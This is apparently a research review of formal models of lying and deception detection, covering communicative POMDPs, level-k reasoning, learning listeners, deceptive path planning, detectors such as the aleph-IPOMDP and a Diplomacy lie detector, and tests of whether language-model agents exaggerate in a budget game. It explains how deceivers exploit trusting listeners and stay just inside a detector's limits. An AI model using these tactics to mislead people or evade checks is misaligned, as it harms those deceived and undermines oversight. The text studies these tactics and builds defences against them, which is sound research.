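If the listener initially gives the true door a probability of 0.5, the lie fools it for any positive weight $\beta$. If the initial probability is 0.7, $\beta$ has to exceed 0.29. When $\beta$ is above 0.5, the lie fools even a listener that was certain of the truth.

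A level-1 speaker has a reason to lie only because it expects a literal listener. If the level-0 listener couldn't use messages, as in a standard POMDP, the speaker would expect the same result whatever it said. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, point out that this would defeat the purpose of communication in the model. If sending a message also didn't reduce the speaker's reward, the formula for sincerity would make a level-1 speaker equally likely to say "left" or "right" in every state. A level-2 listener would then learn nothing from the message, a level-3 speaker would expect its messages to be ignored, and so on. This is the planning version of a babbling equilibrium. The literal listener prevents it by giving words a meaning at level 0, as honest speakers and naive listeners do in the economic models.

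A level-1 speaker also has no reason to protect its credibility, unless the designer lets $\beta$ fall after bad experiences. It models a listener that has no opinion of the speaker, so it doesn't expect a lie to make the listener trust it less later. With a fixed $\beta$, only speakers at level 2 or above can face a trade-off between a lie now and a bigger lie later.

Level-0 speakers might learn to send false messages without modeling anyone. Gmytrasiewicz mentions drongos, birds whose false alarm calls scare other animals away from food. A speaker could learn such a call because it has worked in the past. The call is false by its accepted meaning, but it isn't a lie by Mahon's definition, because a speaker with no model of its audience can't intend anyone to believe it.

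### Two agents and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the model with a two-agent version of the tiger problem. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. A listening agent hears a growl from the tiger's side 60% of the time. The agents share payoffs, and both know this. Each earns 20 if both open the door with the gold, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. If one opens a door while the other listens, each earns 9 if the door has the gold and loses 101 if it has the tiger. If both listen, each loses 2.

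Agent $i$ is at level 2. After hearing its first growl, from the left, it considers four possibilities, because the tiger may be on either side and its partner may have heard a growl from either side. In the next round, the partner truthfully reports that it believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6. The last column below shows the effect of this message before $i$ takes the second growl it hears into account.

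| Tiger | Partner's belief in "left" | Probability before the message | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Left | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |

The message eliminates the two cases in which the partner heard a growl from the right. It has the same effect as an extra growl from the left, and a second growl of $i$'s own then raises its belief to 0.77. If $i$ keeps hearing growls from the left and its partner keeps reporting honestly, its belief changes as follows:

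| Step | Partner's message | Belief with messages | Belief without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | none | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | "0.6" | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 4 | "0.77" | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 | "0.88" | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.94 |

With messages, $i$ is confident enough to open the right-hand door at step 5. On its own it would need until step 8.

By step 4, the partner's confidence comes partly from what $i$ told it, so $i$ could easily count its own first growl twice. The update avoids this because $i$ tracks how its partner reached 0.77, by hearing two growls and reading about one of $i$'s. Agent $i$ adds only the partner's two growls to its own three, and the five together give 0.88. At step 5 the total is seven, four of its own and three of its partner's, so its belief matches the one it would reach alone at step 8.

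The messages also help the agents coordinate. If $i$ is 94% sure that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth about 16 when its partner does the same, about 2 when its partner listens, and −100 when its partner opens the left door. On the last step, if $i$ expects its partner to listen, it needs to be 90% sure before opening a door. If it expects its partner to open a door, it should open the same one however unsure it is, because listening yields 9 instead of 20 if the tiger is behind the other door, and −101 instead of −50 if the tiger is behind that one.

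### A partner who may be a foe

Neither agent in this example has a reason to lie, because both want the same thing and know it. Gmytrasiewicz discusses the alternative in one paragraph. If $i$ suspects that its partner has different payoffs, the report of 0.6 might come from a partner that heard a growl from the right and wants to send $i$ to the wrong door. The partner could expect this to work because it models $i$ as a literal listener. Gmytrasiewicz calls the details beyond the scope of the paper and leaves deception to future work, so the 2020 paper defines the calculation a liar would need but has no worked example of an agent choosing to lie.

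A simple version shows how doubt changes the update. Agent $i$ has heard one growl from the left, so its belief is 0.6. It thinks its partner is a friend with probability 0.8 and otherwise a foe that reverses its report. The partner has also heard one growl and says that the tiger is probably on the left. If the tiger really is there, the probability of this message is

$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$$

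and if the tiger is on the right, it is 0.44. Agent $i$'s belief becomes

$$\frac{0.6\times0.56}{0.6\times0.56+0.4\times0.44}\approx0.66$$

instead of the 0.69 it would reach with a partner it fully trusted. The probability that the partner is a friend rises only to 0.81, because two unreliable growls often disagree even when both agents are honest. A friend's report would match $i$'s own growl 52% of the time, and a foe's would match it 48% of the time. Better hearing makes a large difference:

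| | Growls 60% accurate | Growls 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the message | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Belief after "left" from a certain friend | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Belief after "left" from a probable friend | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Probability of a friend after "left" | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Probability of a friend after "right" | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Learning the truth afterwards helps less if the partner hears badly. If growls are 60% accurate, the partner would have to make four false reports in a row before it was more likely to be a foe than a friend, whereas one false report would be enough if growls are 85% accurate.

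The foe in this example follows a fixed rule. A foe that planned its message for a fully gullible listener ($\beta = 1$) would do better to report a certainty of 0.99, since 0.6 wouldn't persuade the listener to open a door. But a friend that has heard one growl can honestly report only 0.6 or 0.4, so a level-2 listener would know that 0.99 came from a foe. A level-1 foe can't foresee this because it doesn't know that the listener is modeling it.

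### Solvers and listeners that learn

Later papers filled in some of what was missing. In 2021, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz published a point-based solver for CIPOMDPs, which computes good plans for a sample of beliefs instead of all possible ones. They later wrote that it divides the possible messages into a fixed set, assumes that the level-0 listener is gullible, and covers both cooperative and deceptive cases. *Telling Friend from Foe* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2021), presented at a workshop on trust, took a Bayesian approach to sincerity and deception.

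In the two-door game, a solver that assumes listeners are gullible would select a lie for the rival even if real listeners no longer believed rivals.

The 2023 paper replaces the gullible listener with one that learns. This listener still has no idea why anyone would send a message, but it counts how often each message arrives in each state. If it has received message $m$ in state $s$ a total of $n(s,m)$ times, it estimates the probability of receiving $m$ in that state again as

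$$\frac{n(s,m)+1}{\sum_{m'}n(s,m')+|M|}$$

where $|M|$ is the number of possible messages. Since the listener can't see the state, it keeps a joint belief about the state and the counts.

A small example from the paper shows how the listener learns about the speaker. There are two states, and the listener starts out thinking that the speaker's messages are equally likely to be always right, random or always wrong. It then makes an observation that is 85% accurate and receives a message that agrees with it. The message leaves the listener's belief in the observed state at 0.85. But the probability that messages are always right rises from a third to 0.57, and the probability that they are always wrong falls from a third to 0.10. The listener has used its observation to check the speaker, so it can rely on the speaker more in the future.

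In simulations of the tiger game, the listener's estimates came close to the true message frequencies within 30 steps. In another test, a listener that received the same message at every step became more certain than an agent that received no messages. This is weak evidence that messages help, because a listener can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz also give an approximate version of the update that tracks a limited sample of possible states and counts, and it gets closer to the exact answer as the sample grows. They designed it for Monte Carlo planners, which estimate the value of a plan by simulating many possible futures. Researchers could use such a planner to study how more sophisticated agents treat a listener that learns.

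They warn that this listener may be open to a bait and switch, which they leave for future work. The two-door game shows how that could happen. Suppose the listener sees where the gold was after each round, and a rival tells the truth eight times when the gold is on the left and eight times when it is on the right. The listener then estimates that the rival says "left" with probability 0.9 when the gold is on the left and 0.1 when it is on the right. When the rival starts lying, the listener follows its messages. After one lie, the listener is still about 83% sure that the same word is true when it hears it again. If the rival spreads its lies evenly over the two doors, it can tell 16, one for each true message, before the listener stops following them.

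The coarse listener in the earlier six-round game had the same weakness, but it stopped trusting the rival after one lie because it had at least a poor model of who might be speaking. The counting listener has no such model and keeps only an average.

### Planning around an observer

Other researchers make the planning problem easier by assuming that the listener only watches. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to go around an obstacle while another car approaches. It can show that it will yield by slowing down or moving over, or it can flash its headlights. Their model is a communicative observer-aware Markov decision process. The agent has a type, such as "yielding" or "insisting", the observer has a belief about that type, and the agent's reward at each step is

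$$R=\lambda R_d(s,a,m)+(1-\lambda)R_b(b)$$

where $\lambda$ is now a weight between 0 and 1, $R_d$ is the reward for the task itself and $R_b$ is the reward for what the observer believes. To make the agent easy to read, a designer rewards beliefs close to the truth. To make it secretive, the designer rewards the observer's uncertainty. In a CIPOMDP, the other agent's beliefs matter only because they affect what it does, but here the designer decides directly whether the agent benefits from a false impression.

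An agent in this model can combine movements and messages to reveal its goal. In one maze, the agent is heading for one of five possible goals, and its first few steps make two of them unlikely. It then sends "green", which makes one of the remaining three unlikely, and "square", which leaves only the true goal. If it had sent "green" at the start, one of the two goals made unlikely by its steps would still have been a strong candidate.

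Miura and Zilberstein prove that their model is a special case of the CIPOMDP in which the observer is passive, the agent knows the observer's type from the start, both see the physical state, and the observer also sees the agent's actions. In their examples, a level-2 agent influences a level-1 observer that assumes the agent is at level 0 and unaware of being watched.

That observer allows for false messages but doesn't consider why the agent might send them. In the experiments, it assumes that at each step the agent sends a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. It gives a repeated message as much weight as the first. Suppose the five goals are equally likely, three are green and two are blue, and the agent is heading for a green one. Ignoring what the agent's route reveals, a single false "blue" lowers the observer's belief in the true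 goal from 0.2 to 0.09, and three in a row lower it to less than 0.01.

In half of their 60 maze tests, Miura and Zilberstein rewarded the agent for keeping the observer uncertain. The tests compared ways of searching for a plan, and the main finding was that choosing the message and the movement separately sometimes improves the search. The tests don't show how well the plans would work on people, and Miura and Zilberstein list user studies as future work.

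Research on deceptive path planning uses similar observers. The agent picks a route that hides its destination, as a van carrying cash might. A route has no literal meaning, so it can't be a lie, but it can deceive. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), Cao, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the observer learns from earlier trips. Their observer was a neural network first trained on honest routes. On each trip it saw roughly the first half of the route and predicted which of five goals the agent was heading for. It was then shown the true goal and the rest of the route, and adjusted its predictions. Cao and colleagues ran the 400-trip experiment 100 times.

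A planner built for a fixed observer did well at first, because the observing network had seen few deceptive routes. But the planner kept using much the same route, and the network learned to connect the start of that route with the true goal. By the last trip, the network recognized the goal early on, much as an agent can infer the truth from a rival it knows always lies.

Adjusting the route after each trip wasn't enough either. An agent that did so was always adapting to the observer as it had been on the last trip, but the observer had since learned from that trip. Cao and colleagues' method makes the same adjustments after each trip, but every two trips it also changes their starting point so that they will work better against the observer's next version. Its routes became more varied over time, and it kept the observer's belief in the true goal lower than any other method did, though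 its routes were slightly longer. In a further test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer predicted. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose most slowly for agents using the new method.

The comparison depends on unusually detailed feedback. After each trip, the agent learns what probability the observer gave to each goal, and the new method uses this to anticipate what the observer will learn. A company that moves cash would rarely know what the robbers had guessed. In the two-door game, the rival at least sees which door the listener opens, so it can notice when its lies stop working if it considers more than one model of the listener. A planner with a single fixed model of a gullible listener would attribute each failure to chance and keep lying.

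## Depth of reasoning: deceivers, sceptics and detectors

Once a listener expects lies and a rival's lies stop working, each agent needs a better model of the other. Suppose the listener in the two-door game knows it faces a rival, and each agent assumes the other reasons exactly one level less deeply than it does.

As before, a level-0 listener opens the door the rival names, so a level-1 rival lies. A level-2 listener expects the lie and opens the other door. A level-3 rival expects that, so it tells the truth and the listener opens the empty door. Kongming trapped Cao Cao this way with campfires. A level-4 listener expects the truth and opens the door the rival names, like the level-0 listener. A level-5 rival therefore lies again, and the pattern repeats every four levels. The table gives the rival's payoff.

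| | Level-0 listener follows the message | Level-2 listener opens the other door | Level-4 listener follows the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 rival lies | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level-3 rival tells the truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Level-5 rival lies | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent one level above its opponent always wins, but an agent three levels above always loses because it overestimates how deeply its opponent thinks. For example, a level-3 agent tells the truth to a level-0 listener, which believes it. An agent five levels above wins again because it behaves the same way as an agent one level above.

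A level-1 friend names the true door, a level-2 listener opens it, and agents at deeper levels have no reason to do anything different. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) points out this contrast between friends and rivals, and deals with the cycling by borrowing an idea from the economist Colin Camerer and his co-authors. Each agent assumes that its opponent might be at any of several levels and responds to the whole mixture. If a rival thinks that 50% of listeners are at level 0, 30% at level 2 and 20% at level 4, it expects 70% of them to follow its message, so it lies. Adding a few deeper listeners changes the 70% slightly, but the rival still lies. It is following the earlier rule for when to lie, using the mixture of levels to calculate the probability that the listener will act on the message.

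### What people do

Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that people playing a game much like the budget game were more truthful and more trusting than equilibrium predicts. Reasoning only a few levels deep would have this effect, because it cuts short the escalation in which the engineer adds its bias $b$, the manager subtracts it, the engineer adds $2b$, and so on. If requests have no upper limit, a manager who knows how much to subtract can work out the right budget from a request at any level.

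Even a manager who subtracts the wrong amount learns a lot. With a bias of 0.05, the manager's squared error is at most 0.0025 if the two players are one level of reasoning apart and at most 0.01 if they are three levels apart. The average squared error in the best equilibrium is 0.016. But lying costs or gullible managers could also explain the finding.

Oey and her co-authors designed a game to test more directly whether liars think about their listeners. Two players see a box of red and blue marbles. The speaker draws ten, which the listener can't see, and reports how many are red. If the listener accepts the report, the speaker earns a point for each red marble reported and the listener earns one for each blue marble. If the listener rejects a false report, the speaker loses 5 points and the listener gains 5. If the listener rejects a true report, the speaker scores as usual and the listener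 gets a 5-point penalty.

If the speaker draws four red marbles, the truth earns 4 points, and a report of seven earns 7 if the listener accepts it and −5 if not. A speaker that counts only its own points does better on average with this lie than with the truth if the chance of rejection is below 25%. For a report of ten, the threshold is 40%, but an evenly mixed box would produce ten red marbles less than once in a thousand draws, so a listener has good reason to reject that report.

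In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles. They thought they were playing another person but were playing a computer. The share of red marbles in the box was 20%, 50% or 80%, and for some students the speaker earned points for blue marbles instead of red. Oey and colleagues compared the speakers with four models:

| Model of the speaker | Prediction when the box contains more red marbles |
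|---|---|
| Everyone adds a small amount to the truth | no change in the lies |
| Some people never lie, and the rest add a small amount | no change in the lies |
| The speaker thinks listeners reject reports at random | no change, always the largest lie |
| The speaker thinks listeners reason about speakers | larger lies, because they are more plausible |

Students lied more often when the truth was worse for them, and the numbers they falsely reported varied with the contents of the box. When a speaker who earned points for red had drawn five red marbles, the average false report was 4.8 with a 20% red box, 5.5 with a 50% red box and 6.3 with an 80% red box. Only the model in which speakers expect listeners to reason predicted this shift. The 4.8 average is odd because it is below the true count of five. The analysis counted every false report as a lie, so some of these may have been mistakes.

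The listeners weren't gullible, since their trust also depended on what the speaker wanted. When the box held equal numbers of red and blue marbles, they were most likely to accept a report of 3.6 red marbles if the speaker earned points for red, and 6.6 if the speaker earned points for blue.

These results show that people think about the other player, but not how many levels of reasoning they use. An earlier conference paper, *Designing good deception* (Oey, Schachner and Vul), also tested an "oracle" model, which is given the exact rates at which its opponent lies and accuses. It needs no beliefs about beliefs, yet its predictions were much like the recursive model's. In both models, a speaker with a poor draw claims an average one, and a listener grows more suspicious as the claims get higher. In a model with no theory of the opponent, the listener would also suspect very low claims,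 because very low draws are as unlikely as very high ones. The 193 students in that paper's first experiment rejected high claims much more than low ones.

The second experiment in the 2022 paper separated what speakers believed from what they thought listeners believed. The listener could see only part of the box through a window, while the speaker could see the whole box and knew what the listener saw. A speaker might know, for example, that the box was 20% red while the listener saw a sample that was 80% red. The 258 participants adapted their lies to what the listener believed even when they knew that belief was wrong, which is hard to explain by a speaker's private dislike of large lies. However, their knowledge of the whole box slightly influenced their estimates of the listener's belief.

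### Deceivers and skeptics in simulation

In simulations, a researcher can set each agent's level of reasoning instead of guessing it from behavior. In *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting*, Brok (2023) used Colored Trails, a game in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide the colored chips that each needs to reach a secret goal on a board. Brok added messages in which an agent names a goal location, truthfully or not.

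Honest agents did as well overall as agents that could lie. Reasoning more deeply about the partner helped more than being able to lie, or being able to send these messages at all. This is less surprising than it would be in the two-door game, because agents in Colored Trails gain from trade. A partner that believes a lie about an agent's goal may offer chips that are useful only for the false goal. Brok suggests looking for more specific conditions in which lying might help.

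Brok bases the assumption that lying requires a model of the other agent's mind on a definition by Hans van Ditmarsch, Petra Hendriks and Rineke Verbrugge. They define a liar as an agent that says something it believes to be false and intends the listener to think that both of them commonly believe it. A level-1 rival can't have this intention, because the level-0 listener in its model has no beliefs about what the speaker believes. By this definition, the simplest deceiver in the two-door game isn't a liar, although it meets Mahon's definition.

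In other games, deeper reasoning leads to deception first and then to skepticism. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* summarizes work on a game in which a seller tries to infer from a buyer's behavior which of two items the buyer prefers. A buyer that can predict this inference shows interest in the item it likes less. A seller that expects this trick hardly changes its beliefs in response to the buyer's behavior, so the result is close to babbling.

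Alon finds that reasoning more deeply about others can harm the agent that does it. Such an agent sees through bluffs more easily, but it also reads intentions into random or harmless behavior. Alon connects this with paranoia, which researchers usually attribute to a weak or faulty ability to model other minds.

### Why Bayes' rule doesn't expose a deeper deceiver

In the planning models, an agent can represent only agents that reason less deeply than itself. A level-3 rival models a level-2 listener, so a listener that considered that rival possible would be level 4 by definition. A level-2 listener therefore gives the level-3 rival a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it.

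This can go badly in the two-door game. Suppose a level-2 listener sees where the gold was after each round. It considers two types of speaker: a friend that names the true door 95% of the time and a level-1 rival that does so 5% of the time. It initially assigns a 40% probability to the speaker being a friend, so it expects the first message to be true with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. Because this is below one half, it opens the door the speaker didn't name.

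The speaker is actually a level-3 rival, which can do the same calculation. It tells the truth and wins. The listener then sees that the message was true and raises its probability that the speaker is a friend to 0.38/0.41, or about 0.93. The rival lies in its next message because the listener will now follow it.

| Round | Probability the listener gives to a friend | The listener | The rival | Winner |
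|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | opens the other door | tells the truth | rival |
| 2 | 0.93 | follows the message | lies | rival |
| 3 | 0.40 | opens the other door | tells the truth | rival |
| 4 | 0.93 | follows the message | lies | rival |

The lie returns the probability that the sender is a friend to exactly 0.40, because it is as strong evidence against this as the true message was for it. The rival can repeat this cycle forever and win every round. The listener updates correctly every time, but attributes the contradictions to a friend's occasional mistakes or a rival's occasional slips.

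*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference in depth part of its definition of deception. A deceiver must reason more deeply than its victim, gain from its policy, make the victim favor a wrong idea of what the deceiver is like, and lead the victim to a worse decision. The depth condition excludes some cases that other definitions include. In the earlier table, the level-1 rival's lie sends a level-4 listener to the empty door, but this isn't deception by the paper's definition because the listener reasons more deeply than the rival.

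### Checking whether any model fits

The listener could still notice that something is wrong. A friend that is right 95% of the time has only about a 0.2% chance of naming the wrong door in at least three of six rounds, and a level-1 rival is equally unlikely to name the right door that often. Bayes' rule only compares the two types, and since both fit the record equally badly, neither becomes more probable. A listener that checks how well each type fits on its own can reject both after six rounds. It won't know what the speaker is doing, but it can stop relying on its model and toss a coin, which limits the rival to winning about half the rounds.

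This is the idea behind the ℵ-IPOMDP (pronounced "aleph-IPOMDP"). It adds a test and a fallback policy to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, the planning model that the CIPOMDP also builds on. The agent simulates how each type of opponent it can represent would have behaved, then makes two comparisons between the simulated behaviour and what it has seen.

The agent starts by checking the pattern of the opponent's actions. If the type's actions should be independent of one another, the agent compares how often each action occurred with how often that type would choose it. Otherwise, it uses the file-compression program gzip to compress the observed sequence and 200 simulated ones, and checks whether the observed sequence shrinks by an unusual amount. Repetitive behavior compresses well, so an opponent that pretends to be random but keeps doing the same thing stands out.

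The agent also simulates how much it would have earned by now against each type and checks whether its actual total is unusually low or high. A deceiver may be able to imitate a type's actions, but it usually profits only by leaving the victim with less than the victim expected.

The agent permanently rules out a type that fails either comparison. When no types remain, it switches to a policy that doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent. In a zero-sum game, it chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. In a game where both sides can gain, it uses a "grim trigger", refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game even though this hurts the agent too. An opponent that reasons more deeply can predict this reaction, so the threat can influence the opponent before the agent carries it out.

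### Results in two games

Alon and colleagues tested the method in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a proposer has one unit of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If not, both get nothing. The paper numbers its levels from −1, but here they start at 0 for an agent that models nobody, as in the other examples.

One kind of level-0 proposer makes random offers, and the other starts close to zero and offers more after each rejection, up to a limit. A level-1 responder can quickly tell them apart. It rejects low offers from the second kind until they stop rising, but accepts every offer from the random proposer, because rejecting one would cost it money without improving the next.

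A level-2 proposer takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the other kind of proposer would almost never make, and then offers very little. A random proposer makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so a long run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence, and the responder keeps accepting. In the simulations, the proposer kept 40% to 70% more than the responder expected.

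The aleph test detects what the responder's belief update misses. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A responder that receives 0.1 in every round gets a total of 1.2, more than four standard deviations below the average. A run of identical offers also compresses more than a random sequence would.

Against a responder that ran these checks, the deceptive proposer still pretended to be random, but it had to make more varied and more generous offers. At one setting, the ratio of the proposer's total earnings to the responder's fell by more than 40%. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean the responder earns more. Against a proposer with a low minimum profit, the best settings roughly doubled the responder's average from 0.1 per round, while other settings cut it by more than half. Against a proposer that wanted to keep at least half of the money,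 the responder usually earned less than 0.1, because the proposer soon triggered the punishment and both lost.

The zero-sum game has two players, one choosing a row and the other a column. Chance chooses one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may know which. The column player has to infer it from the row player's choices over 12 rounds, because neither player sees any payoffs until the end. In the first table, the row player receives these amounts from the column player:

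| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the other table, the bottom row looks better and the left column is the safe choice for the column player. A level-0 row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. In the table above, the top row is then worth 2 on average and the bottom row 2/3, so the row player chooses the top row. A level-1 column player sees this, infers the correct table and plays the middle column, so both players earn 0.

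A level-2 row player chooses the bottom row to suggest the other table. A column player that believes this plays left and loses 4. A level-3 column player knows that the bottom row is a trick and plays right, so the row player loses 2 per round. The level-2 row player can't represent an opponent that does this on purpose, so it attributes the losses to random choices and continues.

With the aleph test, the row player notices that no level-1 column player would behave like this. It switches to the top row, which has the better worst case and is also what the honest level-0 player would choose. The column player then does best by returning to the middle, and both earn 0, so the row player stops losing without working out how the column player had beaten it.

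### False alarms and excessive suspicion

A listener that quickly suspects deception also punishes honest speakers. In the ultimatum game, a responder that accepted every offer from a truly random proposer earned about 0.5 per round. Adding the aleph test lowered these earnings to about 0.4, even at the test's most tolerant settings. The chance of wrongly rejecting a random proposer was just under 0.5 at those settings and almost 1 at the strictest.

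This is because the 40% reduction in the earnings ratio came at a setting that accepts a total only if it falls between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A truly random proposer's total therefore falls outside that range more than half the time at each check, and a single failure rules the proposer out permanently. No combination of settings was best against both kinds of deceiver and the random proposer.

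A mismatch doesn't prove that the opponent is a deceiver. The agent may have started with poor estimates, or the opponent may have made a mistake. A less sophisticated opponent can also cause a mismatch, because the agent in this model represents only opponents exactly one level below itself. The agent can also treat unusual generosity as a warning sign. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no answer with a measure of how well each type fits, which would allow a milder reaction to weak evidence.

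The test can also miss deceivers. A deceiver that knows the test's settings can simulate it and stay just inside its limits, as the proposers did for several rounds. An opponent that behaves exactly like an honest type until the last round gives the agent nothing to detect, and erratic behavior makes any anomaly harder to see. But imitation limits how often a deceiver can lie. In the two-door game, a level-3 rival passing for a friend would have to name the true door nearly every time, and the listener would benefit from following it.

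### Following the incentives

The aleph test needs a history of behavior, but a listener can judge a single message by asking what the speaker would gain if the listener believed it, as the students in the marble game did. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a lie detector built on this principle for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so nothing forces them to keep their promises. In one example, France believed Italy's promise to attack Munich. Italy didn't attack, and Germany took Burgundy and then Marseilles from France.

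The detector translates a message into a proposal about what each player should do. It then uses CICERO, a Diplomacy program developed by Meta, to estimate how good each combination of moves would be. Let $i$ be the listener and $j$ the speaker. Their proposed moves are $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_j$, the moves they might make instead are $a_i$ and $a_j$, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the estimated values of the resulting positions. The detector calculates three quantities:

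$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)$$

Bait is what the listener gains by accepting the proposal if the speaker keeps its word. Switch is what the listener loses by accepting if the speaker breaks its word. Edge is what a speaker planning to break its word gains if the listener accepts. A proposal looks too good to be true when all three are large. A small neural network combines the three numbers with the wording of the message to determine whether to flag it.

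Wongkamjan and her co-authors tested the detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, from games between people who had marked their own lies. The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. Its precision (the share of flagged messages that were lies) was 0.95, but its recall (the share of all lies that it flagged) was only 0.238.

The researchers wanted high recall, so that the detector would prompt players to think twice about suspicious offers. Instead, their detector rarely flags a message but is nearly always right when it does. A player could trust its warnings, but the lack of a warning would offer little reassurance, because about 6% of the 980 messages it didn't flag were lies, compared with 8% of all the messages.

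Of the 61 lies the detector missed, 41 contained no proposal about specific moves, so it had nothing to calculate. These included false excuses and false assurances of loyalty. Correcting the translations of the other 20 by hand raised recall only to 0.30.

In the single false alarm, Germany offered Russia a deal that Germany could have profited from breaking, and then kept it. Evidence about incentives can show whether a speaker has a reason to lie, but a speaker with such a reason may still tell the truth because it dislikes lying or values its reputation.

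For comparison, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 to judge the messages directly. It flagged 45.5% of them as deceptive, with a precision of 0.095 and a recall of 0.551, which is little better than flagging messages at random. It tended to treat any difference between a player's proposal and CICERO's predicted moves as a sign of deception, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. Because the model was small, its failure is weak evidence of what larger models can do.

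The incentive-based detector did less well on a larger collection of games between people and CICERO. Human reviewers compared the promises in the flagged messages with the moves that followed and found 72.7% of the flags correct. Nobody had marked the lies in these games beforehand, so the detector's recall is unknown.

A newer approach trains a language model to reason about what a speaker wants it to believe. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AVCORP* that a deceiver reasons one level above its target, and that people mostly reason at the first or second level, so a detector should reason at that depth too. They used a version of Avalon in which two "Evil" players sabotage missions while pretending to be on the side of three "Good" players. One Good player, the investigator, records what every other player probably believes and, for those under strong suspicion, what they want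 others to believe about them.

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 statements from such games. On 25 games excluded from training, their best version matched Claude Opus 5.5 and outperformed three other leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Language models had written most of the dialogue in the collection under instructions about which tactic to use, so success on those games might partly reflect familiarity with that style. On 20 games between people, which are a better test, every trained version outperformed the original model on a score that combines precision and recall.

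## Do language-model agents lie as the models predict?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Researchers turn it into an agent by describing a game in a prompt, including the agent's role, payoffs and possible actions, and treating its replies as messages and moves. If the agent maximizes its payoff, it should follow the rule for when to lie. It should lie more as its interests diverge from the listener's, because a successful lie then gains it more. It should also lie more when the listener is trusting, and less when the listener is likely to detect the lie.

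Permission to lie should not affect how often an agent lies, because it doesn't change the payoffs. An agent that lies more when given permission behaves as if lying carried a penalty that the permission removed.

The payoffs reach a language model only as words in a prompt. Developers train language models to predict text and, in most cases, to give answers that people rate highly, not to maximize those payoffs. An agent that departs from the formal models' predictions may therefore be bad at strategy or pursuing something other than the stated payoffs.

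### Exaggerating by exactly the bias

The closest test of the theory uses the budget game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the engineer's role. Each model received the true figure, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent a message. The bias ranged from 0 to 0.12, and the models sent 39,569 messages in all.

The models reported the true figure when they had no bias, and otherwise added the bias to it. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported figures were within 0.002 of the true figure plus the bias. Exaggeration therefore rose with the conflict of interest, as the theory predicts. The amount they added would be best if every manager were gullible, but a strategic manager would subtract it.

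The listener in this study was a statistical program fitted to the messages, so it learned how much each model exaggerated, subtracted that amount, and recovered nearly all the information. On a scale where 0 means babbling and 1 means full disclosure, the messages scored 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the most informative equilibrium allows only 0.18. The speakers gained nothing by exaggerating, since this listener would have chosen the same budget if they had told the truth.

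The models may not have been lying, because most of their messages were bare numbers. If an engineer who needs 0.30 million sends "0.34", the message could be a false claim about the project, or it could be an open request for a budget of 0.34, which can't be false. Telling the models to be honest or to maximize the payoff had almost no effect on how much their messages revealed, which would make sense if the models treated the numbers as requests.

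In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiments, the language models rarely used the vague intervals of the equilibrium unless they were told how many it has. With that hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models that don't write out reasoning before they answer almost never did. But the hint may have let a model copy a textbook formula. When the researchers gave a number too high for any equilibrium, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly corrected it, in 9% to 35% of messages. Using the intervals would also have been a mistake against this listener, since the hint increased the speaker's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

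The study also shows how easily an automatic measure can go wrong. The researchers' first decoding program read "Interval 7" as the number 7, so GPT-5.5 appeared to divide the scale into only two parts. In fact, 80% of its messages stated one of the seven correct intervals. The researchers confirmed this pattern by searching the messages for the intervals directly.

### Broken announcements

Announcements about future actions are harder to classify, because a broken promise is a lie only if the speaker didn't expect to keep it when making it.

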